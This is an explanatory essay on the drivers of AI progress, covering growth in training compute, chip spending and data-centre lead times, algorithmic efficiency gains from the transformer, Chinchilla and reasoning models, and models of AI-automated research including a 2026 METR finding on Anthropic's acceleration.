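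Training compute grows with the number of chips, their speed and the length of training runs. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* gives figures for the first two. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, and its site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. The middle of that range would be a 19-fold increase in the number of chips in four years, with each chip about 8 times as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs for frontier language models has also grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020.

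| Factor | Yearly growth | Share of total growth (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 2.1× | 46% |
| Faster chips | 1.7× | 33% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 21% |
| Together | 5.0× | 100% |

The product matches Epoch AI's trend for training compute, though partly by luck. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Combined with longer training runs, that gives a factor of only 3.6 a year.

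Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in the computation a dollar buys. According to Epoch AI, training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. Since training compute grows by a factor of 5, the computation a dollar buys must grow by 5/3.5 = 1.43. Longer runs use more chip-hours and account for a factor of 1.4 in the cost growth. The remaining factor of 2.5 is spending on more hardware at any one time. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. If budgets stopped rising too, it would grow by only 1.43 a year, all from cheaper computation.

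### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more training, but with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length L is worth

L · e^(−rL)

which is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that better methods stretch each unit of computation threefold a year and that hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35. That makes r = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

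A developer can train for longer than that, but would get a better model by starting later. Faster progress shortens the best training run, to under six months if methods improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range. The 1.4-fold yearly growth from longer runs will therefore probably end within a few years, and developers would have to buy more chips to replace it.

### Davidson's wake-up and the boom after ChatGPT

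In January 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a model of AI takeoff that includes a sudden rise in spending. As Scott Alexander describes it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, only a few risk-seeking investors pay for large training runs before a date called "wake-up", and compute grows at its existing rate. Afterwards, everyone sees that AI matters, and investment grows about as fast as munitions spending in wartime or the chip industry in its fastest booms. Davidson guessed that wake-up would come around 2034. Alexander already thought that far too late when he reviewed the model, and added that a single date simplified a gradual process.

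Chip sales jumped soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars, according to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. We can use these estimates to separate the growth in spending from the improvement in what buyers got for it.

| Period | Spending on AI chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought |
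|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 to Q4 2023 (nine months) | 4.1× | 0.98× | 4.0× |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5× | 1.4× | 3.6× |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.8× |

In 2023 all the growth in new capacity came from spending, but by 2025 better chips contributed more than extra money did. That growth has been roughly steady since 2024 despite a sharp slowdown in spending, which a new chip generation partly offset.

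The spending column looks like an S-curve. If the curve's initial growth rate was that of 2023, more than sixfold a year, growth in 2025 had slowed to about one-fourth of that rate. By the formula for estimating a ceiling, spending would level off at about $63 billion per quarter, barely above the level at the end of 2025.

AI computing capacity almost certainly kept growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies had been raising capital spending by about 70% a year and planned similar growth for 2026. Epoch AI also found no statistically significant slowdown in new capacity since 2024. At the end of 2025, the average dollar bought about as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300, its newest chip with recorded sales. Unless buyers switched heavily to Google's and Amazon's own chips, capacity could therefore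 keep growing at that pace only if spending rose a lot. A single S-curve of catch-up investment fits this evidence poorly, and a catch-up surge followed by steady growth of 60% to 70% a year fits it better. Growth in training compute similarly slowed around 2018 without stopping.

Revenue from customers may now be sustaining the AI spending that investors first funded. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. These revenues are still small compared with total AI capital spending of nearly $1 trillion in 2026, though many other businesses also use AI chips.

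Unlike Davidson's wake-up, the boom did not visibly change the growth rate of frontier training compute, which was about the same before and after ChatGPT. Much of the new hardware was used for something other than frontier training. The five largest AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 is split about evenly between research and serving customers.

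But without the spending boom, training compute would probably have fallen below its old trend. In early 2023, the world's quarterly AI chip sales were equivalent to about 130,000 H100s. The first stage of xAI's Colossus 1, which had 100,000 H100s in September 2024, would have taken more than 75% of those chips.

### Growing faster than the economy

As with post-training compute, any part can outgrow the whole only until its share reaches some maximum. The time this takes is

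years = ln(S/s) / ln(g/h)

where s is the present share, S the largest possible share, g the yearly growth factor of the part and h that of the whole. A small s allows many years of fast growth, but each tenfold rise in the share uses up the same number of years.

Leading developers' share of the world's AI chips has been growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total and keep growing at those relative rates. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and exceeds 80% after five. From then on, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

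Total AI capital spending has less room to grow. At nearly $1 trillion, it is almost 1% of the world's yearly output. If it grew 70% a year and the economy 5%, it would reach 10% of output in under five years. To keep the stock of compute growing fourfold a year, with performance per dollar improving 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

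A single training run is much further from such limits. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million, and if the cost of record runs grows 3.5-fold a year, one would not cost $1 trillion until about 2031. Grok 4 used roughly a quarter of 1% of the chip-hours available worldwide in a year, so training compute can grow faster than total capacity for some time if developers give training a larger share of their chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year and total capacity 2.6-fold, a single run would need all the world's chips after about nine years. The practical limit would come much sooner, because no developer controls more than a fraction of those chips and all developers need chips to serve customers.

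Borrowing lets developers spend money before they earn it. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the systems, guarantees part of the repayment on $30 billion of this. The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. Epoch AI also found $15.2 billion in loans for five data centres, backed by Google if the tenant stops paying.

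An article in The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and puts the investment needed by 2030 at up to $7 trillion. Completed deals are better evidence about 2026 than a projection for 2030, and they show that lenders were willing to lend. But the deals rely on guarantees from Google and Broadcom, which can't grow without limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Developers also have to order capacity before they know demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that buying too much cuts into profits, while buying too little leaves customers with usage limits and outages, as happened at Anthropic.

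### The staircase of chip generations

Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023 (90% interval: 36% to 66%), but unevenly. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year. The H100 became slightly better value as its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, but in late 2024 the GB200, a Blackwell chip, offered 1.9 times the H100's performance per dollar. Blackwell chips made up a fifth of spending that quarter and nearly four fifths a year later.

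A forecast that extended the trend in chip cost-effectiveness from either before or after mid-2024 would have been badly wrong, but the jumps average out over several generations of chips. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016, a gain of 49% a year over nine years. These figures use the speeds on specification sheets, so real gains vary by workload.

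Blackwell is unlikely to have started the faster growth in measured ability, which began with the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI's data show no Blackwell sales until the following quarter. The H100 is more likely to have started the 2023 surge in capacity, but it offered only about a quarter more performance per dollar than the A100, and average performance per dollar didn't rise that year. Capacity grew mostly because buyers wanted many more chips. In both cases, new hardware helped an existing trend continue but didn't start a new one.

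### What spaces out the steps

Nvidia decides when each generation of its chips arrives, and between generations buyers can only get more of the current one. Epoch AI suggests that weak signs of slowing in 2026 may reflect such a gap, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July. Other suppliers can fill some of the gap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and more powerful models accounted for the rest of the increase.

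Chips also need parts that other factories make. A March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* named advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processors, as the bottlenecks of 2025. High-bandwidth memory is stacked memory that feeds data to a processor quickly, and packaging joins the two. Spending more on processors can't raise output while either memory or packaging is in short supply.

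The chips also need buildings and electricity. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Colossus 1 took only 122 days to build, but it came into service almost two years after ChatGPT was released. Epoch AI treats the launch of Colossus 1 as the point when the investment boom began to deliver finished data centres. From then until May 2026, the capacity of the largest site grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, though errors in the estimates mean the factor could be between 2.3 and 5.1.

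Better chips need less electricity for the same amount of computing, but they aren't improving fast enough to offset the growth in compute. OpenAI's data centres used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Electricity use tripled each year while compute quadrupled, so efficiency contributed only a factor of about 1.3 a year. With the same efficiency gains, if OpenAI could only double its electricity use each year, its compute would grow about 2.7-fold annually.

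Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how delays grow as a developer invests more.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 to 30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
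| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. Investors would rather raise spending in stages than risk everything at once, so longer delays also make them wait longer for evidence that the last stage paid off. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's compute would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030 if it kept growing 2.2-fold a year, but that longer delays would postpone this to about 2035.

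So far, spending has moved faster than that argument suggests. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 figure, and Anthropic's lenders committed money before its revenue surged. Investors may be less inclined to wait than Epoch AI assumed, but their willingness to spend early doesn't shorten the time it takes to build a chip factory.

### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

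Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how slower growth in compute would affect METR's measure. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute C multiplied by A, a number for how far better methods stretch that compute. Developers find better methods by running experiments, which take compute E:

horizon = F(A · C)

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−β) · E^λ

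The exponent λ says how much more compute for experiments helps, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. For A to grow steadily, the right-hand side of the second equation must stay constant. This requires A's growth rate to be λ/β times that of E. If F is a power law with exponent γ, and C and E both grow at the rate g, then

growth rate of the horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

All the rates are logarithmic, so halving g halves the growth rate of the horizon. With the paper's rough estimates of 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, the horizon grows at 0.89 times the rate of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every 7 months, as in METR's original trend. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes almost 14 months to double.

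Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth stays near its trend until about 2028 and then slows. They forecast that a one-month horizon at 50% success will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown begins.

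One test of the power law used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members had similar training methods but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had used the compute. The largest models still fell a little below the line. If this shortfall is real, delays will be longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two. Most of the horizons in the test were inferred from benchmark scores, and two families are a small sample.

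The larger problem is that the horizon has since grown faster. METR finds that the horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. Under the formula, compute would have to grow about ninefold a year to produce that, more than twice as fast as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. Something other than the amount of compute must have contributed, so the model probably overstates how much a slowdown in compute growth would slow the horizon's growth. It also leaves out AI systems that do research themselves. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts the horizon's growth by about 45%.

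Becker has since become less worried about delays. He writes in *Straight lines on graphs* that remarkable milestones may arrive before a slowdown matters. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days from Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours in spring 2026, it would reach a working month around mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown. But that calculation assumes that whatever sped up the horizon's growth will continue to do so.

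### Starts that money can bring forward

Spending takes effect fastest when suitable chips already exist. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 site and part of Colossus 2. A developer can also move its own chips from one use to another. A method that starts small, as reinforcement learning for reasoning models did in 2024, can grow on rented or reassigned chips, and its start depends mainly on a decision to back it.

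Renting AI chips doesn't add to the world's supply of them. The hourly price of renting one rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. When prices rise, extra spending partly determines who gets the chips, so a new phase starting at one company may delay one at another.

When a training run needs more hardware than exists, its earliest possible date depends on orders placed years before. Meta's Hyperion site is due to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. Running for nine months at 30% of its peak 16-bit speed, it could deliver about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by that October. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, a run would need 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then. A developer could close some of the gap with lower-precision arithmetic or by linking several sites, which companies have so far done only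 on a smaller scale. A new site funded at the end of 2026 would typically open around the end of 2028, too late to add compute by October.

Epoch AI expects no single site to overtake Colossus 2 in capacity until October 2027, and then three sites to set records within about three months. More money could probably make later sites larger, but it can do little to speed up these three.

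## New methods as triggers of new phases

Money can buy more chips once a method works, but it can't determine when someone discovers the method. Whether AI methods improve in a few large steps or many small ones partly determines how much growth depends on such discoveries.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

Researchers usually measure the improvement from a new method as a gain in compute efficiency. A method that reaches the old result with a tenth of the training compute is a tenfold gain. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute efficiency of language models had risen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that total to particular inventions.

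In ablation experiments on a small transformer, they swapped one modern component at a time for an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components gave less than a twofold gain. All the tested changes together, including the move to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Published estimates for changes they didn't test, such as better training data, bring the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

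These first experiments used very little compute, so Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) and transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes more compute. The compute savings from refinements to the transformer since 2017 barely grew with scale.

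The transformer's gain grows because its error falls more steeply as compute, C, increases. After subtracting the error that no model can avoid,

LSTM error = a · C^(−p) and transformer error = b · C^(−q), with q greater than p

A transformer can therefore match an LSTM trained with compute C by using an amount proportional to C^(p/q), which gives

gain ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

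The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 OpenAI's researchers advised putting most of any extra compute into more parameters. Two years later, DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that parameters and data should grow equally, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use ten times as much of each. Using 30 times the parameters and 3.3 times the data instead would waste part of that compute, and the waste grows as budgets increase beyond those of the small experiments behind the 2020 advice.

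Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of data and parameters | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

By this account, one invention produced most of the progress in eleven years. The figure of 352 is uncertain, though, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years tuning transformers and hardly any time tuning large LSTMs, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total even when the difference between the exponents was varied by 25% in either direction.

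### Smooth yearly estimates

Epoch AI's estimates seem to describe much steadier progress. Its article *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists studies with central estimates between 3 and 20 times a year, and ranges that together run from 1.5 to 400. Its author's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

The calculation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows why the ranges are so wide. Ho and colleagues estimated k, the capability that a model gains from more compute, by comparing models of different sizes from one family. They then estimated Δb, the yearly rise in capability at a fixed amount of compute:

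yearly efficiency gain = e^(Δb/k)

Averaging over three generations of Meta's Llama models gives k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, which implies a gain of about 6× per year. Small changes in k change this estimate a lot because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Llama 2 alone gives 4× per year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×.

Studies can also agree by accident. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates, all implying that costs halve every six to eight months, measure different things. Two concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running a model.

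These estimates all assume smooth progress, so none is evidence that it came in many small steps. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods help equally at every scale, and noted that they lacked the data to test this. If that assumption is wrong, a smooth trend doesn't require new inventions. Suppose developers keep training one kind of transformer but use 4.1 times as much compute each year, the average growth for notable models. Its efficiency wouldn't rise relative to a slightly older transformer, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it would rise 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the gap between the two widens with scale.

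In the start-rate formula, each technique multiplies the total by a factor M. For a method like the transformer, M keeps growing for years after the method appears, as long as budgets grow. If compute stopped growing, measured efficiency would flatten too, and an observer might wrongly conclude that researchers had run out of ideas.

Training data has improved in many small steps. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that paired typical model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with typical public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both together gave about a 15-fold gain over six years (1.57 times a year), much less than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two separate gains would give. The data gains came from successive rounds of collecting and filtering web pages, though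 The Pile, a deliberately varied collection, did worse on these tests than the collection before it.

The experiment starts two years after the transformer appeared, so it couldn't have recorded the largest step. Its small models may also benefit more from careful filtering than large ones, which have enough capacity to tolerate poor text. Together, the two studies suggest a rare large step in model design, followed by years of small improvements in data while growing budgets increased the benefit of the large step.

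### The parts of a reasoning model

The next large step was the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. But most of what OpenAI needed to build o1 had existed for years.

| Part | Available from | Time before o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on results that a program can check | October 2017, for the game of Go | 6 years 11 months |
| Prompts that make a model reason step by step | January 2022 | 2 years 8 months |
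| Training a language model on its own correct solutions | March 2022 | 2 years 6 months |
| A strong base model | March 2023, with GPT-4 | 1 year 6 months |
| Room for more than 30,000 tokens of reasoning | March 2023, with GPT-4 | 1 year 6 months |
| Cheap inference | No single date | – |

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, with the winner determined by the rules of the game. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Google researchers described in January 2022, needs no training. The user shows the model worked examples, and the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Two months later, researchers at Stanford and Google combined written reasoning with checking by having a model attempt problems and training it on the solutions that reached the right answer. This is close to the basic idea behind reasoning models, which appeared two and a half years later.

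Reasoning training was of little use without a capable model to apply it to. It uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produces correct answers, so a model that never solves a problem has nothing to learn from. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. However, the base model needs ability more than size. In 2025, Khatri and colleagues got clear gains from a model with only 8 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as GPT-3 had.

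The cost of inference, or running a trained model, matters because reinforcement learning consists largely of having the model write answers. If it writes 16 answers of 10,000 tokens to each of 50,000 problems, one pass through the problems takes 8 billion tokens. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites an informal analysis in which the cost of running a language model of a given ability halved about every 3.6 months from November 2021. At that rate, the cost fell 32-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in September 2024. A training run that used 1% of a developer's pretraining budget in September 2024 would have used about a third of it in March 2023. Few companies would risk that much on an unproven method. Customers also pay for a reasoning model's long answers every time they use it.

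Among the parts that outsiders can date, cheap inference on a model as good as GPT-4 probably came last. The main rival explanation is know-how. Khatri and colleagues showed that details of the training recipe can change the best performance reinforcement learning can reach, and that the recipe that looks best in short trials can be the wrong one. OpenAI may have spent much of those 18 months finding a recipe that worked, and it hasn't published when it found one.

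What happened next fits both explanations. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less training compute. DeepSeek may have taken a shortcut by training on other models' outputs. But such a quick response suggests that competitors already had most of the components and lacked a working method, or the confidence to pay for one.

### Ideas that wait for hardware

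The breakthrough in reasoning models depended on both an idea and more compute. The idea was available early, but it became worthwhile only when good models became cheap to run.

The transformer had a different history. Eth and Davidson leave open whether growing compute made its invention possible. The small experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it would have been useful earlier, because it beat the LSTM by a wide margin with less compute than AlexNet used in 2012. The start of that curve seems to have waited for the idea, and later hardware determined how high it rose. (Some of the advantage comes from refinements after 2017, and researchers also needed compute to find the design in the first place.)

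The Chinchilla correction depended on compute in another way. The old advice was wrong partly because it came from small experiments, and following it did little harm at that scale. The mistake became worth correcting only once researchers trained larger models.

In all three cases compute affected how much the method was worth, but it determined when the new phase began in only some of them. A slowdown in compute would therefore reduce what existing methods deliver and also leave some new ones unnoticed, because a method with a better exponent can look unremarkable, or even worse than the old one, in a small trial. Small trials can also overstate a method's value. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale.

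### Whether large steps will become rarer

Counting the transformer, Chinchilla and reasoning models as the large steps since 2012 gives three in about 15 years. If such steps arrive at random at a constant rate, three in that time is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average gap of anything from 1.7 to 24 years. The gaps between the three were about five years and two and a half years, but two gaps are too few to show whether large steps are becoming more frequent. The list is also debatable, since the gain from Chinchilla was a hundred times smaller than the gain from the transformer.

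Economic theory gives a reason to expect fewer starts for the same effort. A model by the economist Charles Jones, which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies to AI, has the same form as the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for better methods, with the number of researchers L in place of compute for experiments:

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as ideas become harder to find. For A to grow steadily, the number of researchers L must keep growing, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as L.

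Eth and Davidson call this ratio r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software's effectiveness doubles when total past research effort doubles. For computer vision, they report an estimate of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). If that held for language models, efficiency could keep tripling every year only if research effort grew 2.2-fold a year. With r = 4, the top of their guessed range for AI software in general, effort would still have to grow 1.3-fold a year. AI companies can hire at such rates for a while, but the supply of able researchers can't grow that fast for decades.

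Even with falling returns, growth without another breakthrough would more likely slow than stop, contrary to some versions of the chain view. This assumes that developers still had more compute and usable data to add. More compute still lowers a transformer's error, and better data still helps. The nearest thing to a measurement is the growth of models without reasoning, which still gain 6 ECI points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier. Filtering the same web pages can't help forever. Data written by AI models might extend the supply, but the experiment with yearly text collections didn't test it.

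### When AI systems do the research

The number of researchers could grow much faster if AI systems did the work. On fixed hardware, the amount of AI labour is compute multiplied by A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β (equivalently, r > 1), each improvement speeds up the next. If r is below 1, progress slows even if AI systems do all the research. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling takes a month.

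| Returns to research (r) | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 days | 55 days | 74 days | 100 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 12 days | 7.6 days | 4.8 days |

Even the slowing case brings a 32-fold improvement in ten months, so r doesn't have to exceed 1 for the change to be dramatic.

Estimates of r lie on both sides of the threshold. Eth and Davidson list 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They put AI software between 1 and 4. But all this progress happened while compute was growing, and for fixed hardware they lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2.

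That reduction reflects the first of two obstacles, AI researchers' need for chips to run experiments. More efficient software eases this need by reducing the compute each experiment uses, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. The results of Gundlach and colleagues weaken this argument, since small experiments understate the value of the most valuable changes. Epoch AI considers a software explosion less likely for this reason, though its higher estimates of the speed of software progress make one more likely.

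The second obstacle is the time it takes to train each new model. Developers could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could shrink to 20 days and still have ten times the effective compute. Forethought shows that if each generation of AI takes a fixed time to build the next, growth can be faster than exponential, but it can't approach infinity at a finite date, however large the improvements are. That would require the time per generation to shrink towards zero. Once developers can't shorten it further, the explosive phase ends, and the whole episode may look like one more S-curve.

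Data may be a further limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it. It addresses the objection that AI systems would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years to collect.

### What happened in 2026

The faster growth in measured ability since September 2024 probably didn't come from AI systems doing research, because they could do little of it at the time. Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that it didn't believe its models had sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Naam (2026) was still making the sceptic's case in late September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*

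METR then published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the 0.9 increase in speed, the models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times.

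The evidence for a speed-up is better than the evidence for its cause. METR had test scores for all of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, and the line through them becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so much of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is secret.

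The finding also covers only one company, Anthropic. If the whole frontier had moved 1.9 times as fast for a year, it would have gained about 13 ECI points on top of the usual 14. Epoch AI's dashboard still showed a straight line on the day METR published. Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors, or the unreleased models may explain the difference.

Doubling progress probably requires much more than doubling research work. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance doesn't directly give Anthropic more chips or data, and that research has steep diminishing returns. In Jones's model with λ = 0.5, for example, research effort would have to quadruple to double the growth rate.

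Such a speed-up lasts only if AI's contribution keeps increasing, as it would if every new model were a better researcher than the last. If AI quadruples research effort once and then adds nothing more, growth in Jones's model jumps at first but falls back to its old rate as ideas become harder to find. With r = 1.4, software ends up 4^1.4 ≈ 7 times better than it would have been, equal to 21 months of progress at a threefold yearly gain. This one-off boost is itself an S-curve. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

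AI systems may mostly be speeding up work on curves that people have already started, so faster progress doesn't necessarily mean that new ones are starting more often. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, reports that AI agents write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. METR cautioned that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. This kind of work suits the many small steps, such as comparing two ways of filtering data. It could also make large steps happen sooner by letting researchers try more ideas, but nobody has yet traced a step as large as the transformer or the reasoning model to an AI system.
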